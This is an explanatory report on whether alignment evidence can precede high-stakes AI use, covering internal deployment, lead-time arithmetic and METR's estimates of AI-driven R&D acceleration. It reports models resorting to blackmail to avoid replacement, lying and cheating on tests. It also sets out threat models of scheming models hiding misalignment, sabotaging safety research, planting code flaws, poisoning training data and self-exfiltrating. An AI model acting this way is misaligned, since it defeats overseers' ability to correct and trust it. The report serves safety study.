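# Whether alignment evidence can arrive before the first high-stakes use of an AI system

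## What lead time, decisive evidence and high-stakes deployment mean

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody anticipated during training. A misaligned system pursues something else. It may cheat on a task and hide the cheating. In the cases that worry researchers most, it would work against the people overseeing it.

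The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train a model to behave well, test it, monitor it in use and widen access to it in steps. Some researchers expect this routine to be enough even for much more capable systems, and expect the evidence to show it. Others expect the routine to fail, possibly with little warning. Evidence could in principle settle the disagreement, but it protects people only if it is complete before a developer relies on the model for work where failure would do serious harm. Tests take time, and laboratories put new models to work quickly, starting with their own research.

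### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large number of examples to produce text, including computer code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's test results for the model, says it was trained in the usual stages. In pretraining, the model learned from web pages, other public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Post-training, a further round of training, then turned it from a predictor of text into an assistant with the values that Anthropic had written down in what it calls Claude's constitution.

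Anthropic saved snapshots, which are versions of the model captured during training. Staff can test or use a snapshot before the final version exists. A test result applies to the snapshot tested, and the version that staff use a month later may behave differently.

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving an early version to its staff at large. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The review went well, and widespread internal use began on 24 February 2026. This stage is called internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. It can last a long time. According to the same paper, OpenAI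 used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to customers.

Release means making a model available to customers or the public. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, but only to a small number of partner organisations for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Release also doesn't have to be a single event. Anthropic (2026) describes a later model that came in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

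A pre-deployment evaluation is a test run before a model enters a given use, but "deployment" may mean internal or public use. The 24-hour review came before internal use. Most of the results in the system card concern the final snapshot, so they came before release but after staff had started working with an earlier version. Evaluation awareness can also distort tests, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. Monitored use, in which people or automated reviewers watch the model do real work, is less artificial, but it provides evidence only after use has begun. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute are independent of the developer, and they test models or review developers' claims about them.

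Developers then write up their findings. A risk report is a developer's assessment of the risks that its models pose, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is one example. A safety case, which is more demanding, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use.

### The dispute over ordinary practice

"Ordinary practice" here means the post-training, evaluation, monitoring and staged release that leading laboratories already use to align models, without a new theory of alignment or a much stricter kind of institution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long held that a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least human ability across most intellectual work) needs far more. When a researcher asked him in November 2017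 what a good AGI project would look like, he listed six requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*: a trustworthy chain of command, the ability to keep research secret, strong security, a credible commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset", and enough resources to stay well ahead of less careful rivals.

Yudkowsky graded each from "token" upwards, and his standard for "adequate" is severe. Adequate security means that a major government could not quietly steal the system, which runs in a guarded server room with no internet connection. Adequate alignment mindset means that the technical lead has already shown the ability to invent deep new alignment measures and has almost unlimited influence inside the organisation to carry them out. The project has also written down the assumptions its alignment depends on and keeps checking whether they are true.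 He thought that no existing project came close. He also doubted that a good programmer with ordinary caution could ever succeed by following a written scheme, because some of its ideas would turn out to be wrong and somebody would have to notice before the disaster. Good test results would therefore reassure him little, because he fears a flaw that nobody on the project knew to look for.

The document predates today's language models, and the reply to it rests on how those models have behaved. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that existing tools "will probably suffice". He points to an Apollo Research experiment in which a model, playing a stock trader under pressure, traded on an inside tip. When the experimenters' instructions firmly forbade or encouraged such behaviour, its rate went to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. To Garriga-Alonso this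 looks like a subordinate guessing at what the boss wants. In another study that he cites, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Cheating on training tasks, he adds, has been rarer than the classic theory of misalignment would predict, and models too weak to hide a plot have never written one down in their step-by-step reasoning. (He was "not fully certain" of all this, and a later edit to a footnote allows that the post may have been naive.)

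Leike (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, gives a more measured version in *Alignment is not solved*. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one model places the target model in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown and tries to draw it into misbehaviour, and another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

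Many people hold views between these two positions. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky found it plausible that aligning roughly human-level systems would be easy, and also plausible that it would be extremely hard. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If so, whether ordinary practice suffices depends partly on how much of it a laboratory does.

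### What would count as decisive

Decisive evidence is evidence strong enough that informed people on both sides would accept it as settling whether ordinary practice suffices for a given model and use. The evidence of 2025 did not meet that standard. In the comments under Garriga-Alonso's post, for example, people disagreed about what a ChatGPT transcript showed, and reading it did not settle the matter. One reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF. It made them up, and when he insisted on real ones it made up more. He thought this was close to lying because the inventions seemed meant to please him. Another commenter saw ordinary hallucination, arguing that an invented quotation naturally looks like what the user wanted, just as an invented weather report looks like a weather report. When a participant repeated the request, the free version of ChatGPT admitted that it could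 not read the file, and the paid version gave one short quotation that really was in it.

Better evidence would have to address existing objections. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers current models fairly well aligned but argues that aligning them has been only the easy version of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge it, and the misaligned models found so far have been easy to detect, often because they stated their bad reasons outright. Two harder cases remain largely untested: systems whose work is too complex for people to check, and systems trained intensively on long-running goals in the world, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence is useful. Leike concedes much of this, describing present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people still understand the outputs.

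Evidence of success would need to come from the model itself, or from one similar enough to stand in for it, with the tools and permissions it will have in real work. Hubinger suggests testing models on records of what laboratory researchers actually ask them to do, though he expects that models will eventually recognise even these tests, since records of the past differ from the present. There would also need to be reason to think that the tests could catch a model that is hiding something, and that they cover tasks people cannot check themselves. Sceptics, for their part, need to name in advance a result that would satisfy them, because testing cannot settle the disagreement if no result would.

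It takes less evidence to show that ordinary practice is insufficient than to show that it suffices. The claim that it suffices covers every situation the model will meet in a given use, so one serious failure can refute it, while a clean record does not rule out failure in situations that nobody tried. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, intermediate ones, and pessimistic ones, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable. It warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic later described one way this could happen, in which a misaligned model decides that it cannot risk getting caught and does nothing noticeable for many months, even after public release. Good behaviour in that period would not prove alignment.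 The company thought such concealment very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, and for anything weaker.

The asymmetry has limits, though. People can dispute whether an incident was a failure, as they did over the invented quotations. A failure may also count against a snapshot without counting against the practice, which ordinarily includes finding and repairing faults. According to Leike, early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. A failure is stronger evidence against the practice when it persists after the repair, or when the tests miss it and it appears later in real work.

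### Lead time

High-stakes deployment is use in which a misaligned model could do serious or irreversible harm. Lead time is the time from when the evidence is complete to when that use begins. It is negative if the use begins first.

The arithmetic below is this report's own, and the values are invented. Count from the day of the first usable snapshot. Testing takes *t* days, and the developer waits *g* days before high-stakes use. Then

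lead time = *g* − *t*

With *t* = 40 and *g* = 1 the result is −39: the evidence is complete 39 days after the use has started. Now suppose that evidence about the previous model carries over to the new one, and that the previous model's first usable snapshot came *c* days earlier. Its tests ended on day *t* − *c*, so

lead time = *g* − (*t* − *c*) = *c* + *g* − *t*

With *c* = 60 this gives +21 days.

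A developer can therefore increase lead time by waiting longer, testing faster, or reusing earlier evidence. In the example, the developer would have to wait 40 days instead of one, or finish 40 days of tests in one day, just to bring lead time up to zero. Reusing evidence seems to take much less time, but it works only if the old evidence applies to the new model. If the new model needs ten days of its own tests, lead time drops to 1 − 10 = −9 days.

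The formula assumes that *t* exists, meaning that some finite programme of testing would settle whether the system is aligned. That is a large assumption when the aim is to show that the system is aligned. Testing can end early if the system fails, since a tester who finds a disqualifying fault on the first day does not need the other 39.

Yudkowsky uses "lead time" differently, to mean a project's head start over its rivals. A head start lets a developer raise *g* without losing its place. He wanted a lead of one to two years, and expected that a project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could trust the system with even the most limited task that would keep others from destroying the world. Commercial laboratories work with much smaller values of *g*, as the 24-hour review shows. A negative lead time does not by itself stop a developer from deploying. In *Nobody's on the ball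 on AGI alignment* (2023), Aschenbrenner guessed that the situation would be ambiguous by default, and that people would have to either gamble on deploying a superhuman system or block it.

### Two thresholds for high-stakes use

The value of *g* depends on which use counts as high-stakes, and people often conflate two candidates. One is using a model for AI research inside a laboratory, where it writes code, generates training data and helps build its successors. The other is giving it broad autonomy on outside systems, where it acts unsupervised on other people's computers and accounts.

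Harm can arise differently at each threshold. Of the six pathways to harm that Anthropic examined for Mythos Preview, four involve the model's research and engineering work: deliberately doing poor work on safety research in general, undermining particular safety projects, planting hidden flaws in code, and corrupting the training data of future models. None of these requires outside customers, which is one reason a model can be dangerous before release, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues. A fifth pathway, in which the model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, starts at the first threshold and ends at the second.

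Evidence that a model is safe to release to customers does not automatically show that it is safe to use inside the company. Checking that it refuses to help a stranger break into a website tells us little about whether it would secretly sabotage an experiment on its own successor. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may also have weaker safeguards than the version customers get. It may have access to the company's computing power, its code and perhaps the model's own weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

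Deploying a model internally does not automatically cross the first threshold. Anthropic considers serious harm of this kind very unlikely when people review all of a weak model's work, but more likely when a model does major technical work with very little oversight, as a senior employee would. The first day of internal use is therefore the earliest date high-stakes research use could begin, but it may begin later. Release is an equally unreliable guide to the second threshold, since a company can release a model that only answers questions or give an unreleased model unrestricted internet access.

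Lead time can be positive for one threshold and negative for another. Suppose testing again takes the invented 40 days, research use begins one day after the first usable snapshot, and broad outside autonomy begins 42 days after that, which was the interval between internal use and limited release for Mythos Preview. Lead time is then 43 − 40 = +3 days for outside autonomy, but still 1 − 40 = −39 days for research inside the laboratory.

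## When models enter internal use and begin doing AI research

### Why evidence due at release can come too late

In January 2025, most safety policies at the leading AI companies centred on testing models before public release. METR compared this to the way manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, since buyers bear most of the danger from those products. But a powerful AI system can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Somebody might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model itself might be misaligned. A test just before release does nothing to prevent any of this if staff have already been using the model for two months.

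These dangers have different deadlines. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, whether or not anyone uses the model, and METR noted that training is much harder to undo than use. A company can stop using a model or withdraw it from customers, but it still has the weights to guard. Misuse by employees becomes possible when they get access. A misaligned model might even cause trouble during training. METR therefore asked developers to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. (It still wanted tests before release, which it considered necessary but insufficient.)

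Testing for dangerous capabilities takes less work than collecting evidence of alignment. If a model is too weak to sabotage an experiment without getting caught, its developer can let it work on the experiment without knowing whether it would try. Once the model is capable enough to do so, the developer needs evidence that it would not try or that someone would catch it. That evidence probably takes longer to collect than capability test results, but the developer needs it by the same date.

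Three months after METR's post, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research described three features that set internal deployment apart. The first is weaker safeguards. The second is privileged access, which means that the company's employees, and sometimes its other AI systems, can reach the model in ways that outsiders cannot. The third is privileged application, which means that the company uses the model for its most valuable work, above all automating AI research. Their main worry was that a company would unknowingly give this work to a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. Such a model could gain access to more and more resources through the research, and the company might even have replaced its safety researchers with it.

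They also expected companies to have less and less reason to release their best models. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals and may prefer to keep the system to itself. Some models might only ever be used inside the company, and a rule that evidence must be complete before release would set no deadline for them.

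In 2025 this was largely a forecast, and less was known about it than is known now. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally, and one of their few examples was that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code.

### Dates of internal use and release

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which entered widespread internal use 42 days before its limited release. Internal use doesn't always include AI research, but in this case it soon did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll in which 130 employees from the company's research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. That figure deserves little weight as a measure of speed because people are bad at estimating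 their own productivity. But the poll is good evidence that Mythos Preview was helping with AI research by March at the latest, since people can report much more reliably whether they used a tool.

The wait for wider release was longer. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. For those roughly four months, Anthropic could use the model for research while most of its customers had no access to it.

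Several later models went through a similar period. In November 2026 METR described three unreleased systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the month each one finished training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi identifies Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, as a variant of Model 3. The last column below is calculated from these dates.

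| Model | Start of the interval | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Widespread internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April, to selected partners | 42 days |
| Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | None when METR reported on 5 November | More than three months |
| Model 3 | Training ended in August–September 2026 | 9 November, as the variant Mythos 5.2 | 40 to 100 days |
| Model 4 | Training ended in September–October 2026 | None by 9 November | Still open |

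The rows are not strictly comparable, because staff may start using a snapshot before training ends or wait until some time afterward. Some staff were certainly using very new models, though. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported in October that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If this was Model 4, it was in use within weeks of finishing training.

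The released version of a model can also differ from the one the developer has internally. According to thezvi, the early version of Model 3 that METR received was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Anyone testing Mythos 5.2 in November would therefore have been testing a model slightly weaker at AI research than the one Anthropic already had.

The dates for other developers are less precise. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months, but this was long before models could do much research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses monthly figures that OpenAI published for January to July 2026 on how often AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company. AI was therefore doing such work at OpenAI by January at the latest. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model. In September,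 Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). (Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.) For Meta, the source is METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June and describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report shows that all four companies had internal models by June, but not when any of those models began doing research.

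### A short wait before research use

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called the rule an experiment. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, which a qualified agency could extend, so that people have time to study a new model before developers use it to help build the next one.

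In the earlier notation, where lead time is *g* − *t*, this sets a minimum for *g*. With the hypothetical 40-day testing programme, lead time for capability research rises from −39 days to 14 − 40 = −26 days. Under Amodei's proposed law, it would be between +20 and +50 days. These results depend on the assumption that 40 days of tests would settle anything, but they show that 14 days is short compared with the waits Amodei thinks the law should require.

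The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, because a company that wants better safety research will want to use its most capable model for it. But the two pathways to harm that involve sabotaging safety research arise in this exempt work, so the rule adds no waiting time for them. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety work.

A waiting period also needs a starting date, and choosing one is not simple. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that the industry limit its speed by agreeing on a floor for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining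 loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. This stage can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A clock that starts at the end of pretraining would therefore start too early, and tests run then would measure a weaker system than the one that later does the research. Kaplan supports a delay before a frontier model helps develop its successor, capability tests after training, and auditors based inside the companies.

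### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

A model that tidies up code for a few researchers poses less danger than one the whole research programme depends on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where Anthropic stands between these two. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October.

METR had far more information than outsiders usually do. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures for the amount of computation used in training, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that AI had contributed on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a broad set of topics but left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases,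 Anthropic considered information too sensitive to hand over.

METR's central measurement used AECI, an index on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the central estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old speed, in one year.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. According to the opening of the report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, most, but not all, of the staff on the project held this view, and considerable uncertainty remained.

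Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and a later estimate, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. From the released models alone, thezvi points out, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The results from the internal models rule this out. People who relied on public data would have been some months behind and would have concluded that there was still time.

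#### Whether AI is the cause

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI, but METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. If Anthropic now moves at twice its former speed, and the effects of different causes simply add up, it would still be moving at about 1.2 times its former speed without AI. METR thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since.

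One of those other causes could be a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an improvement could speed up progress for a while even if human researchers had done all the work.

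Higher spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. They left open how much came from AI. METR's exclusion covers only training compute, so both findings could be right if Anthropic was also buying more of other inputs. Naam adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals. METR similarly cautioned that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its current progress look fast by comparison. The index also concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier ones.

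The errors could also be in the opposite direction. Some of the growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation may add speed that the average since October 2025 does not yet reflect.

The largest numbers come from employees, and METR trusted them least. It treated the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. A researcher who writes code several times faster still has to decide which experiment to run and wait for the result, and the company's progress depends on the computing power it has for experiments.

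The record of merged code is more objective but needs just as much interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues from this figure that if a line of code is still as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree, and his estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output need not double the speed at which models improve.

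The evidence that AI is being used is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular speedup. METR's estimate would have to be far off for there to be no acceleration at all, but an 80% share for AI could easily be wrong by a lot.

#### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full version ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster and so make the risks worse.

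This may well be a sensible tradeoff, but it makes the argument over ordinary practice harder to settle with evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders cannot interpret the material themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR, and people who disagree about alignment may disagree about that too.

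### Which lines Anthropic has crossed

Everything so far concerns AI that helps people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR expected that autonomous work might soon play a larger role.

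In September, Anthropic used its own index to rate Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This does not necessarily conflict with METR's finding, because the two measure different things. The index counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and a model can lead a quarter of a company's projects without being able to carry out the few that matter most. Anthropic also produced the ratings with its own models, which is a reason for caution because the reliability of those models is what the field is trying to establish.

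Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. METR's central estimate is very close to a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's own statements on the question. Anthropic first told investors, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed another amendment, stating that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

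Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. thezvi is much more critical. He argues that, because METR had just estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, possibly as much as three, nobody could confidently deny that internal use was doubling the pace. However, the estimate is for Model 4, which is somewhat stronger than the released model, and Anthropic did call its own assessment uncertain.

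The filing's wording has an advantage. A company that acts on a forecast can start its precautions earlier than one that waits to measure a doubling, because estimating a rate takes several months of results. Evidence from the summer suggests why this matters. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration then under way, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its position on the safety policy and its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks. The filing gave the position five days later.

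Whether high-stakes use has begun therefore depends on the definition.

If high-stakes use begins when an unreleased model does substantial AI research, Anthropic had reached that point by March 2026. If it begins when AI doubles the pace of progress, Anthropic says it has met that standard, based on its expectations. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic had met or almost met it in October, but if the true speedup was 1.3 or 1.5 times, Anthropic was well short. If high-stakes use begins when AI can do the most important parts of the work alone, nobody had shown by October that Anthropic had reached that point. Amodei reserves the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement, and he says today's AI cannot do this.

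For some kinds of harm, the earliest of these dates is the relevant one. A model can plant a hidden flaw in code without running a research programme, provided people use its code without examining it closely. Freedom Bunker puts Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's systems at more than 80%. For this kind of sabotage, evidence about Mythos Preview was needed by the early spring of 2026. How bad the damage could be depends on how carefully people check the work, and METR was told that AI was still mainly assisting researchers. That leaves more time to gather evidence against the worst outcomes, such as a model shaping its successor with almost no human oversight.

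### How soon research could run without people

Some forecasts expect AI research to be automated soon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi reads METR's report as suggesting, on a naive extrapolation, that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment is March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress". Todd's dates are extrapolations and OpenAI's is a company goal, so neither is a measurement.

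METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. But the record of recent cautious forecasts isn't reassuring either. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

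Naam makes the best case for a slower timetable. Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, METR's measured time horizon reached four hours with Mythos Preview. Naam finds that on real work inside the companies, the time horizon at the same success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from current capability scores are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

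Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how the tasks were timed and chosen. METR timed capable programmers who were new to the particular problem, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks also tend to be ones that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real assignments are often vague. But even a tenfold difference in speed would not explain the whole gap.

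A large gap can close quickly under exponential growth, so the disagreement is about the rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. To use two invented rates, models would close the gap in 20 months if the real task length doubled every four months, and in five years if it doubled once a year. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts imply. But his data cover only five months and include almost nothing from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing so little.

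Naam's figures are also compatible with METR's. A researcher who gives a model dozens of 15-minute jobs a day can work much faster even if the model could never finish the whole project. Naam's data are a reason to expect that people will remain necessary for longer than Todd's curve implies, but they are much weaker evidence that the deadline for evidence about hidden flaws in code is still ahead, because a model can introduce a flaw during a 15-minute job.

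Faster progress also shortens the deadline by bringing the next model sooner. In the earlier example, reusing evidence from a model 60 days older gave a lead time of +21 days. If models instead arrive every 30 days, lead time falls to 30 + 1 − 40 = −9 days, even though every result still applies to the new model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would raise this to +4 days for the research it covers.

An interval of 30 days is plausible. Based on the midpoints of METR's ranges, Model 3 finished training nearly seven weeks after Model 2, and Model 4 finished about 30 days after Model 3.

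## Whether evidence about one model carries over to the next

Reusing evidence from an earlier model is the easiest way to gain lead time, provided that the evidence applies to the new model. If it doesn't, testing starts again with every model, and a developer that needs 40 days of tests but trains a new model every month will still be testing each model when the next one is ready.

A finding that one model is safe for some kind of work might be good reason to think its successor is safe for that work too. A method of training or checking models might also keep working on more capable ones. People often confuse these two kinds of carryover, and the difference matters for timing. Researchers can build on a method that still works, but the developer may have to apply it to the new model and wait for the result.

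### The case for carry-over

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of the worry, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be irreversible, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already had toy versions of alignment failures to study, and standards for interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) that they could not yet meet. He thinks the need to succeed the first time makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve it before pushing ahead, but that it affects the science much less.

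Much of Christiano's case depends on AI systems improving in small steps. Developers keep training models as their abilities grow, so no method has to preserve good behaviour across a single jump from a weak system to a vastly stronger one. He thinks this also makes it hard for a model to hide how capable it is, because training favours models that do impressive things over ones that hold back. Before any system could design molecular machinery, people would have seen earlier systems do things only slightly less impressive.

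This is a good argument about hidden abilities but a weaker one about hidden intentions, because a model with bad aims can also do impressive work. Christiano grants that, above some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would lead a model to perform well in training, since performing well preserves its influence.

In September 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI posted *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the discussion below the post, an alignment researcher described a series of models, M₁, M₂ and so on, each more capable and more widely used than the last. The researcher argued that for people to get no warning, some model Mₙ would have to start acting covertly, care only about taking over the world, and identify so closely with later models that it waited for Mₙ₊ₖ to act. It would also have to hide all this perfectly while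 doing nothing else perfectly. The researcher thought it far more likely that any covert tendency would change gradually between models, and that people would see it well before superintelligence.

That makes a surprise takeover look less likely. It is less reassuring about sabotage inside a laboratory, because a model can spoil one safety experiment without keeping a secret for several model generations.

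*Alignment is not solved* offers something closer to a track record. In it, Leike recalls growing nervous in early 2025 about the expansion of reinforcement learning, which some researchers feared would produce models that act on their own goals and learn to deceive. Models were already cheating on test cases, lying, and, in test scenarios, resorting to blackmail to avoid replacement. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns. Anthropic then added some example data, training prompts and reward data targeting this kind of misbehaviour. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of misbehaviour in tests was essentially zero, and Leike concluded that his memo had not held up. This is evidence that the method carried over from one model to the next, although Sonnet 4.5 was less than four months old when he wrote the piece.

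Leike's plan also depends less on evidence carrying over between models than a plan to align superintelligence directly would. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that in 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, then co-leads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Leike still calls that problem unsolved. He wants to align a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, and whose work experts can still follow, then have it work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. He expects a series of small improvements to lead from present models to that one, with safeguards improving alongside.

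The handover to the automated researcher is a weak point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that it could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no model attempts sabotage, because alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. A reader of Leike's post pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models will tend to make the same ones. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes.

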